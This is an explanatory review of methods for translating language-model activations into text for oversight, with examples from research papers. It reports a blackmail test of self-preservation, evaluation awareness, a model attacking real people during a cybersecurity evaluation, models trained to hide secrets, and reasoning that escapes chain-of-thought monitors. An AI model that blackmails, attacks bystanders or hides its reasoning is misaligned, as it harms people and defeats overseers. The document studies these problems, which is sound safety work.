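# Reading AI models through a learned translator: how activations are turned into text, how the text goes wrong, and the risk of relying on one translator

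## Activations, translators and what an overseer learns from the text

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT turns input text into output text by computing with long lists of numbers, called activations, that mean nothing to a human reader. An activation translator takes one of these lists and describes it in sentences people can read. Most of the people who want these descriptions are overseers, meaning the company staff, government testers and outside researchers who have to judge whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and for what reasons. Anthropic already uses translators when it tests models before release. The descriptions are fluent, but some are false, and the wording alone gives a reader little help in telling which.

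In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model Claude Opus 4.6 reads, in a simulated setting, that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail Kyle to avoid being replaced. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a run in which the model did not blackmail him and never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. But the translator's text for that run included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

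If that sentence is accurate, the good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seemed, because the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested. If the translator fabricated the sentence, an overseer who acts on it discards a valid test result. The *target model* is the model whose activations a translator reads, and a *readout* is the text the translator produces for one activation.

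### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and revises it in a long series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a result from the token's current list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds that result to the token's list. If h₁₀ is the list after the tenth layer, h₁₁ is h₁₀ plus the eleventh layer's result. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

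Here, an activation is the residual stream at one layer and one token. It is a vector, a list of numbers that gives a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A model's activations can be laid out like a spreadsheet, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and let it write the second. The first line and its line break are about eleven tokens, so in a model with 60 layers (a made-up but ordinary figure) they would fill about 660 cells, each holding thousands of numbers. A translator is usually given one cell. The first line doesn't mention a rabbit, but the translator's text for a cell at the line break repeatedly mentioned rabbits, and the model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

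The individual numbers in a cell have no labels. Much of the research on activations uses the working assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space. The further an activation lies along the "French" direction, roughly, the more the model's processing involves French. The assumption holds well enough to be useful, but researchers don't yet know how generally it holds.

### Why the visible text may not be enough

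The obvious way to oversee a model is to read its transcript, the visible text that it read and wrote. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text in which it plans them. The chain of thought gives the overseer more information than the actions do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models which "think" in human language give overseers an unusual chance to spot an intention to misbehave. It also acknowledges that the method misses some misbehaviour and might not last.

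It might not last, partly because models need to write out less and less of their reasoning. AISI researchers set models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best model tested earlier, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports the same tendency in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. A model that can reason this much without writing could also, in principle, work out that it is facing a test without writing that down. The mathematics result doesn't show that any model does so, only that models can now do more reasoning without writing it down.

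Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked how capable models are without a chain of thought and how well they can shape one on demand. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

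In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack by way of software that others depend on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it correctly answered that an attack would harm real people. Neither its written reasoning nor its answers settle what was driving the behaviour, but evidence from inside the model might help.

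*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises an AISI report that drew on interviews with 25 experts. It describes white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, as a promising backstop that cannot yet make up for what overseers could lose elsewhere.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Several white-box tools produce no sentences at all. They matter here because researchers use them to check translators.

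A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as "this text is in French". It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and sums the results, and a high total counts as a detection. Someone must first choose the property and collect labelled examples of it, but running the probe then takes so little compute that, as Taylor notes, some developers have begun using probes in production.

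A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction of one feature from a learned, fixed list and nearly all the amounts a are zero. A person or another model must then work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. The list can also have gaps that nobody predicted.

Researchers usually train this second model because they believe that networks mix unrelated concepts together, and that these must be separated before anyone can study them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes this and argues that most of a network's own neurons can be understood as they are. If that is right, future checks on translators may not need SAEs.

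*Steering* means adding a vector v to a model's activations h to change its behaviour. The result is h + αv, where α sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained a vector for "this is a test" by taking the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracting those for a matched prompt without that statement. Probes and SAEs can show that an activation contains some information, and steering can show that changing that information changes the model's behaviour.

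Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a probe or an SAE presumably has less capacity than a language model to add information that isn't in the activation, because it performs only simple arithmetic. But it may also miss information stored in a form that weighted sums can't extract.

### Four families of translator

The following methods all use a language model to write the readout, and they differ mainly in how, if at all, that model is prepared for the task.

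- **Patching into another prompt:** researchers insert the activation into a second prompt, in place of some word the model would otherwise process there, and let an untrained model continue the text.
- **Activation oracles:** researchers train a language model to answer free-form questions about the activations it receives as input.
- **Natural language autoencoders (NLAs):** a *verbalizer* writes a description of the activation, a *reconstructor* rebuilds the activation from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match.
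- **Self-explanation:** an overseer asks the target model itself what is going on inside it, sometimes after training it to answer such questions.

The sentence about a constructed scenario came from an NLA.

### From activation to decision

Overseers should not act on a single readout. To measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A second language model, the grader, then read every description and marked whether it showed awareness of being evaluated. A transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions received the mark. The people who decide how far to trust the evaluation are given the share of aware transcripts.

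The amount of text to read explains much of this design. The verbalizer writes roughly 500 tokens per activation, so 50 activations from one transcript yield about 25,000 tokens of description, often more than the transcript itself. A human can read only a sample of that, so a machine has to judge the rest.

Mistakes can enter before the verbalizer writes anything. A sample of fifty tokens from a response several thousand long may miss the place where the suspicion is, and so may the choice of layer. On the blackmail test, the readouts showed awareness less often than the model's visible text did. Token sampling can't fully explain this, because even at tokens right next to a written admission of awareness, the readouts did not mention it.

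The verbalizer comes next, and it can write something false. It also picks its words partly at random, so the same activation gives a somewhat different text each time.

The grader also makes errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the hard part was distinguishing descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a task in a typical test format. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97 percent. That is reassuring, but the rate combines easy and borderline cases, so it doesn't show how often they agreed on the borderline ones, which were the main difficulty.

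The any-of-50 rule makes false marks matter more, because a single marked readout out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. Suppose each readout had a 1 percent chance of a false mark, independent of the others. The chance of at least one in a transcript would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. The actual rate must have been far lower, since the procedure flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Still, a figure such as "20 percent of transcripts" can't be interpreted without knowing the rule that produced it. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and use the figures only for comparisons.

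More recent versions of the chain give the judge a harder task. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure behind Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires that the readouts connect the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated to a concrete choice it made. This is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but it requires inferring causes from text that may already be wrong.

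### Three kinds of claim

A readout can contain claims about the text the model has read, about what the model believes or is computing, and about what it will do next. These kinds of claim need different checks, but the wording often doesn't make clear which kind a claim is.

An overseer can check claims about the input against the transcript. One readout for the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, says that such inventions are easy to catch by comparison with the original text, but that false claims about internal reasoning would be harder to verify. However, an overseer learns nothing new from a true claim about the input, because the information is already in the transcript.

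"The model suspects a test" is a claim about belief, which the transcript can't confirm or refute. ("Belief" here means information in the model about its situation that can shape its output. It doesn't imply consciousness.) The Kyle transcript mentions an engineer, an affair and a planned retirement, so researchers could check a readout of those against the text. The transcript contains no suspicion, which is why the readout is interesting and why researchers have to test such claims indirectly, for instance by making a scenario more realistic and watching whether the readouts change. A translator's error rate on claims about the input gives some idea of how reliable it is, but there is no good reason to assume the same rate for claims about beliefs.

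An overseer can't check a claim about what the model will write next against the transcript so far, but can let the model continue and see whether the claim holds. The rabbit readout passes this check, but that is weak evidence, because a person who had read about the carrot and needed a rhyme for "grab it" would probably guess "rabbit" too, without access to the activations. A failed prediction is also ambiguous, since the model may have had a plan and dropped it.

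One readout for the couplet gave "rabbit" as the final word before the line break, which was false of the input but correctly forecast where the poem was heading. A grader checking the readout against the prompt would count it as a confabulation (a fluent but false claim), while one checking it against the finished couplet would count it as a success. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts may have been misjudged in a similar way. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations, so the readouts may have correctly described the topic and the grader may have mistaken that description for a suspicion.

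In the blackmail case, the overseer most needs to know whether the model would still leave Kyle alone if it believed the situation was real. The readout doesn't show this, even if it accurately reports the model's suspicion. The model might have behaved well because of the suspicion, in spite of it, or for unrelated reasons. cheema makes much the same complaint about the Mythos 5.2 results, which give a rate of evaluation awareness but little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behavior.

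## Readouts without a trained decoder: inserting an activation into another prompt

A language model can summarise a passage in its prompt with no special training for the task. In early 2024, two groups of researchers put an activation where the passage would go, and found that the model often continued with a sensible description of what the activation represented (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024, *Patchscopes*; Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024, *SelfIE*). Activation oracles still use this method, but add training.

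### From one prompt to another

The procedure takes two runs. In the first, the target model M processes a source text S, and the researcher saves the activation h at layer ℓ and token i. In the second, a model M* processes a different prompt T, which has a placeholder such as "x" at position i*. At a chosen layer ℓ*, the researcher replaces the placeholder's activation with h. M* then computes the remaining layers and generates a continuation, which is the readout.

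Researchers call the overwriting step *patching*. In symbols, it is

h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ)),

where h̄ is the placeholder's activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues specify where the activation comes from as (S, i, M, ℓ) and where it goes as (T, i*, f, M*, ℓ*).

M* is often the same model as M, in which case f can leave the vector unchanged. If the models differ, their vectors may have different sizes, and a direction that represents "French" in one may not represent it in the other. Researchers then run both models on the same texts and fit an affine map, f(h) = Ah + b, choosing the matrix A and the vector b to bring f(h) as close as possible to M*'s activations.

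Inserting one model's activations into another model can work well when both belong to the same family. The 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open model, generally described the 7-billion version's activations better than the smaller model did. Results between families have been poor so far. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues mapped activations from Llama 3.1 into Ministral in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026) and got correct answers 0 to 14 percent of the time, depending on the kind of fact. But Llama scored only 4 to 22 percent on its own activations in the same strict set-up, so the mapping wasn't the only problem.

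It is a little surprising that patching works at all, because the activation is often inserted at a different layer from the one it was taken from. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that all the layers use a roughly common format because each layer only adds to a running total.

### A name, layer by layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used patching to trace how a model identifies the person a name refers to. They took the activation at the last token, "Wales", of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and inserted it at the placeholder that ended a second prompt. Before the placeholder, that prompt listed three names with short descriptions, beginning with "Syria: Country in the Middle East", so the natural continuation was a description of whatever had been inserted.

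At layers 1 and 2 of Vicuna 13B, the readout was "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales, not Diana. At layer 4 it described a title that queens hold, and at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. At layer 6 it named Diana, gave the years of her birth and death, and mentioned her humanitarian work. Each layer probably lets the last token take in more of the tokens before it, starting with "Wales" alone, then "Princess of Wales", then the full "Diana, Princess of Wales". For "Alexander the Great", the readouts from Pythia 12B, another open model, went from Great Britain to the Wall Street crash to the ancient ruler. A classifier could have missed the Wall Street crash, because few people would have thought to include it among the possible answers.

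The activation may have held just enough to identify Diana, with M* filling in her dates from its training, so the layer-6 readout doesn't show that the activation stored the dates. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. Cutting the activation off from its source text keeps the rest of that text out of the readout, but it doesn't keep out M*'s own knowledge.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two with a *relevancy score*. For each word of the readout, they take its probability with the activation inserted and subtract its probability with the ordinary placeholder left in, keeping the earlier words the same. If a readout says that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, "Mount Everest" should score high, and the rest should score low if the model was just continuing its own sentence. The score is useful but imperfect. Once "Mount Everest" appears in the readout, "tourist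 attraction" is easy to guess without the activation, so it would score low even if the activation did contain that information. And a high score shows only that the activation made the word more likely, perhaps by prompting M* to recall a fact.

A readout can also describe the second prompt instead of the activation, an error that is easier to miss. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna's readouts moved from a type of pasta (from the fragment "ton") to the hotel chain and then, at layers 5 and 6, to the socialite. At layer 7 the readout became "Placeholder for a variable or concept", which described the "x" in the second prompt, although the activation still represented Paris Hilton. The experiment raised the insertion layer together with the source layer, so at layer 7 the "x" had already passed through six layers before it was replaced, and later tokens could still use its representations from those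 layers. The same contamination may explain why, across 400 names, the match with Wikipedia's descriptions improved for about five layers and then slowly declined.

### Choices that change the readout

Inserting early avoids most of this contamination. Chen and colleagues insert at layer 3, overwriting five copies of the placeholder. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 80 layers, they found that inserting below layer 20 generally worked better than inserting later. They suspect that a late insertion leaves too few layers for the information to reach the token where the model starts writing.

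The best source layer seems to depend on the question. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked for facts about a named thing, such as a country's currency, and accuracy fell when the activation came from a late layer. They think late activations mostly represent the next word. Chen and colleagues asked about the state of an object in a text-based game, and accuracy rose with later source layers. The results may differ because the model can recall a currency from the country's name alone, but needs more layers to gather an object's state from the surrounding story.

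The wording of the second prompt limits what the readout can be. "The largest city in x" tends to produce a city even if the activation has nothing to do with places. M* also has to follow the instructions. Chen and colleagues prompted it to choose between two possible states of an object, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave some other answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the 70-billion version. Apart from those failures, the small model was about as accurate as the large one. A useless readout may therefore mean that M* failed to follow the instructions, not that the activation lacked the information.

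Activations usually get longer in later layers, so a late activation can be much longer than the one it replaces at an early layer, and the following layers then change it relatively little. One remedy is to rescale the activation, as activation oracles do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives their rule for the new vector as r + ‖r‖·h/‖h‖, where r is the vector already at the placeholder, h is the inserted activation, and ‖·‖ means length. This scales h to the length of r before adding it, which discards any information that h's original length carried.

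### Counting a hit at any layer

The scoring rule matters a great deal because there are so many settings to choose from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every insertion layer in their test of factual questions. For each source layer, they counted patching as correct if the answer appeared in the first 20 tokens of the output for *any* insertion layer, and then averaged over source layers. By this rule, patching clearly beat a linear probe on six of 12 kinds of fact. On company chief executives, it scored 48 percent, compared with 5 percent for the probe. But the probe could give only one answer, and it often had very few training examples.

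In a 32-layer model, the rule allows 32 attempts at one short answer, or up to 640 tokens of text. Each attempt has a small chance of a lucky hit, and these chances add up, as they did with the rule that flagged a transcript for one marked readout out of 50. Neighbouring layers tend to produce similar text, so the overall chance of a lucky hit is probably smaller than it would be with 32 independent attempts.

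The success rate of patching also depends on how many plausible answers there are. Li and colleagues trained a model on made-up biographies in which they shuffled people's tastes at random. Under the any-layer rule, patching found the right favourite sport 24 percent of the time and the right board game 27 percent, but the right drink only 1 percent and the right food never. They suspect that so few sports and board games are well known that 32 attempts can hit the right one by chance.

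On six kinds of real-world fact, the any-layer scores in Li and colleagues' experiments ranged from 21 to 73 percent. With a single source layer and a single insertion layer, scores ranged from 6 to 16 percent. Luck can't explain the whole drop, because the stricter test also fixed the source layer, and the insertion layer it used (the first) may be a poor one. The scores were also unstable. The any-layer average rose from 38 to 49 percent when the researchers ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel, so a ten-point gap between two methods may mean little.

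Ghandeharioun and colleagues used an even looser rule for two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. They patched the model's activation for the company into the part of the prompt that asks for its chief executive, and counted a question as a success if any pairing of source layer and insertion layer worked. A 40-layer model has 1,600 such pairings. Patching scored 50 percent on 46 questions, while the model answering normally, with one attempt per question, scored about 20 percent. They call this a proof of concept, which seems right.

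The any-layer rule makes some sense for testing whether the information can be extracted from the activation at all. But an overseer would have 32 readouts, some of which disagree, and no way to check which are correct, so the relevant score is the one for settings fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues' text-game test comes closer to this, since it uses only one insertion layer. Their readouts picked the correct state roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. That matched a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

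### Reading single words: the logit lens and the J-lens

If the insertion layer is the last one, M* has no layers left to compute and the wording of the second prompt stops mattering. What remains is the *logit lens*, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

readout = top-k of W_U · norm(h).

Here norm rescales the activation, and W_U is the matrix the model uses after its last layer to score every token in its vocabulary. The lens keeps the k tokens with the highest scores; Denamganaï uses k = 30. The result is an unconnected list of words or word fragments. The lens treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the end, so for early layers the list is often gibberish.

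Anthropic's *J-lens*, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), corrects for this. It relies on a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. The researchers measured how small changes to an activation at layer ℓ affect the final-layer activations at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

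J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

The readout is the top tokens of W_U · norm(J_ℓ h). The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Because of the averaging, the J-lens lists words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the term *J-space* for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can account for. It compares the J-space to the small share of brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately, but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

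For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer for 70 percent of 50 similar prompts. These results are better evidence than a plausible word list because they show that the model was using the directions the lens identified.

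An older alternative, the tuned lens, fits an affine map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the J-lens does, but it tends to miss intermediate steps. On a question that required the model to think of Mars to answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the layers. Anthropic's wider comparison of the lenses counts a word as found if it appears at any layer. This makes the scores generous, but the ranking is fair because every lens gets the same number of chances.

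The J-lens can't read everything. It produces separate tokens, so "prompt injection" comes out as two words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The readouts also miss some information that the model uses. For example, Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. An overseer therefore can't conclude that the model has no suspicion just because "test" and "fake" are missing from a J-lens readout.

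### What the lack of training does and doesn't buy

Patching needs no labelled activations or example descriptions of them, so the verbalizer can't learn an annotator's assumptions about what activations contain. Fitting an affine map between two models is a form of training, but it doesn't need labels either. Patching also isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, and researchers can try it on a new model straight away. However, whoever writes the second prompt still influences the result. The examples in the Diana prompt all read like encyclopaedia entries, so the output is likely to read like one too.

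The sentence still comes from a language model that knows a great deal about the world. Li and colleagues found that Llama did better on the six kinds of real-world fact when given only the source text and the question than patching did with the activation.

Chen and colleagues used readouts to explain why a jailbreak works on Llama 2, but their explanation is hard to tell from a good guess. They gave the model a harmful request followed by a string of characters, including "!!!!!", that gets it to comply. The readouts mentioned urgency in early layers and a user in crisis in later ones, and the researchers concluded that the model complied to avoid upsetting the user. That could be true, but a model summarising a row of exclamation marks would probably mention urgency whether or not urgency affected the decision. In a separate experiment, they retrained one layer so that its readouts no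 longer described dangerous content, and the attack's success rate fell from 89 to 4 percent. Changing that layer can therefore block the attack, but the experiment doesn't test the explanation about urgency.

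## Decoders trained to answer questions about activations

A model that hasn't been trained to describe inserted activations does so unreliably, partly because a middle-layer activation is unlike anything it normally receives near its first layer. Training might fix this. Researchers would give the model many activations, ask a question about each, and adjust its weights until its answers are right. But it is hard to know which answers are right, because nobody can inspect an activation and write down what it contains.

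### Questions with planted answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, get around this by putting the answer in the prompt themselves. They released a first version in December 2024, and the later work described here builds on it. They place an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before an ordinary question, such as "What color is the sky?" A suitable reply is "It be blue, matey!" OpenAI's o1-preview model then writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as "What is the model's goal?" and "To sail the Seven Seas." The researchers save the target model's activations on the conversation and train a copy of the target model, which they call a decoder, to answer the questions from those activations.

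The question about the sky contains nothing about pirates. But each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the activation at "sky" can carry traces of the instruction. For activations h, a question q and an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | h, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁),

which is small when the decoder gives each successive token of the right answer a high probability.

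Pan and colleagues withheld the activations from the instruction's own tokens in part of the data, because a decoder that always received them could learn to read the word "pirate" directly. They also needed conversations in which the assistant follows the instruction, since otherwise the planted answer would be false. They therefore worded the instructions more forcefully and used a stronger model to write conversations. The dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 cases where the prompt supplies some information.

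The labels still describe the instruction rather than the activation, and nobody checks whether the activation at "sky" retains any trace of the pirate. When it doesn't, training still rewards the decoder for answering "To sail the Seven Seas".

In one test, the target model, Llama 3 8B, pretended to be one of 25 scientists. The decoder received activations only from the user's side of the conversation and had to name the assistant's most famous discovery, which GPT-4 matched to a name on the list. The decoder identified 92 percent of the scientists, while a 1-billion-parameter version identified 12 percent. Pan and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies, and it scored 18.7 percentage points lower than the decoder. When the model played Claude Shannon, for example, its hints about codebreaking fitted Alan Turing just as well.

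So the decoder uses the activations to recover information that can't be determined from the visible conversation. But it recovers an instruction that the target model had read, and a company overseeing its own model usually has a record of that instruction.

The decoder also answered factual questions about a person or thing from its activation, such as which currency a country uses. It averaged 70 percent accuracy across six kinds of fact, compared with 32 percent for untrained patching and 38 percent for linear probes. The probes did better only on the position an athlete plays. Part of the decoder's lead may come from facts it already knew rather than from the activation.

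Pan and colleagues concede that the decoder may hallucinate, because no ground truth exists for activations. They argue that a decoder that mostly made things up could not score this well or successfully steer the target model. To steer, they run the decoder in reverse: they specify an answer, calculate how the activations would have to change to make it more likely, and train the target model in that direction. This is a fair argument that not every answer is invented, but it doesn't help an overseer tell whether a particular answer is.

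### A million training examples

*LatentQA*'s training covers only three kinds of instruction, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists generalisation among the method's open problems. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to widen the training, using a mix of about a million examples. They wanted a model that would answer any question about any activation, including activations from models not used in its training.

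| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 64,000 | An answer to, say, "What is the assistant's tone?" | The planted instruction (data from Pan and colleagues) |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for instance to "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | The tokens just before or just after the activation | The text itself |

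The nearby-text task needs no labels, so researchers can make as much training data for it as they like. It also trains the oracle to recover the input text and answer from that, which is called text inversion.

An oracle's prompt gives the layer the activations came from, then one placeholder per activation, then the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers insert the activations after the oracle's second layer, using the rescaling rule from the previous section. The resulting vector has length ‖r‖·√(2 + 2 cos θ), where r is the placeholder's own vector and θ is the angle between r and the activation. This is at most twice the length of r, and about 1.4 times the length of r if the two vectors are unrelated.

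This limit matters in training. When Karvonen and colleagues overwrote the placeholder instead, as Pan and colleagues do, the activations' lengths grew during training by a factor of 20 with insertion before the first layer and 100,000 with insertion at the later point.

Training an oracle takes little computation. One for Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, took ten hours to train on a single Nvidia H100 chip. But Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that answering one question takes more computation than producing the activation did, because the oracle has to generate several tokens.

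### Finding a secret word

Some tests use model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw or secret so that they can try out detection methods. Another team had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play the game Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never states it. The word doesn't appear in the prompt either, so the oracle can't get it by recovering the prompt.

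Karvonen and colleagues gave each version a prompt demanding its secret word, saved the activations, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21 percent of the time. The best earlier method that used the model's internals, a variant of the logit lens, scored 4 percent. Always answering "moon" would score 5 percent if every version counted equally.

The oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, but it was reading an altered version. Decoders can sometimes read quite different models too. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a decoder interpreted another model's activations, though models explained their own internals better.

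About four in five answers were wrong, so an overseer would see this result less favourably. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

They ran two similar tests. In one, the model had learned to act on the user's gender while denying that it knew it. In the other, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction that it was trained to conceal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle beat every such method across the three tests, but prompting alone worked better than the oracle on the encoded instruction. One effective prompting method was to have the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is…".

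The scoring is stricter than the any-layer rule that inflated patching's results. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test, used separate validation prompts to choose between them, and read only one layer, halfway through the model. The choice of tokens still mattered, and an overseer who doesn't already know the secret has no way to find out which choice works better. Giving the oracle activations from the whole prompt worked better in most tests, but for Taboo the single token that opens the assistant's turn was noticeably better.

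The oracles did worse on facts about invented people. On shuffled biographies modelled on those of Li and colleagues, the oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14 percent of the time, up from 5 percent without training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The low scores may be partly due to fragile knowledge in the models that had learned the biographies, which answered over 80 percent of open questions about them correctly but only about 55 percent of yes/no questions.

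### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could help uncover harmful training. They made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, and bad medical advice. Half of each training set was ordinary chat.

They then ran each altered model and its original on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted the original's activations from the altered model's at the first ten tokens, and gave the oracle the differences:

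Δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(original).

Because the prompt is the same in both runs, subtraction should remove most of what the prompt contributes and leave what the fine-tuning changed. The oracle had never trained on such differences, and it was asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An investigating agent built on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers, and in some conditions also questioned both models, before submitting a theory of what the fine-tuning had been about.

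A grader scored the theories from 1 to 5, and the average was about 2. That is slightly better than questioning the models without using their internals, and equal to the best earlier method, which needs its steering strength tuned over roughly 100 trial runs.

A grade of 2 means that the agent identified the topic, such as finance or medicine, but did not find anything wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that 2 may be the practical maximum, since only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its topic. That defence is only partly convincing, because the right topic plus a hint that something is wrong earns a 3, and all six models had been trained on bad advice.

 

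### What more varied training adds

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on the hidden-instruction data alone, then added the classification data, and then the nearby-text data. The full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best result in the other two.

Adding datasets also adds examples, so the researchers compared mixtures of 400,000 examples each on Qwen3-8B. The mixture that included nearby text still did better on most measures, although it contained fewer questions and answers. Increasing the total to a million examples improved results further, so variety and quantity both seem to matter.

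However, the gain depends on the model. On the three secret-keeping tests, an oracle trained only on hidden instructions roughly matched the best earlier internal methods. It was also more sensitive to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), scoring 91 percent on the gender test at its best rate and 65 percent at the next best.

Additional training on nearby text can also make an oracle worse at answering questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 on up to three million such sequences before teaching them to answer questions. On a test about hints in the model's reasoning, the oracles trained on two and three million sequences tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

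### Forcing the answer through a list of concepts

An oracle gives an answer with no account of which part of the activation it rests on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to supply one by putting a narrow passage between the activation and the decoder:

h′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc h + b).

The matrix W_enc scores the activation against 32,768 learned concepts, and b adjusts the scores. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result into a vector for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so its selection of concepts can't be tailored to the answer.

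This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict text. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads 32 tokens of web text. The activations for the last 16 pass through the bottleneck, and the decoder must predict the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the concepts and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as marital status.

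With enough training text, the bottleneck only slightly reduced performance on questions about users' age and gender, which the researchers had held out of training. On harder tasks, it sometimes reduced performance a lot. Huang and colleagues asked what the model was thinking about during jailbreaks. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50 percent of the time, while every other method did so less than 30 percent of the time. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the score. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method.

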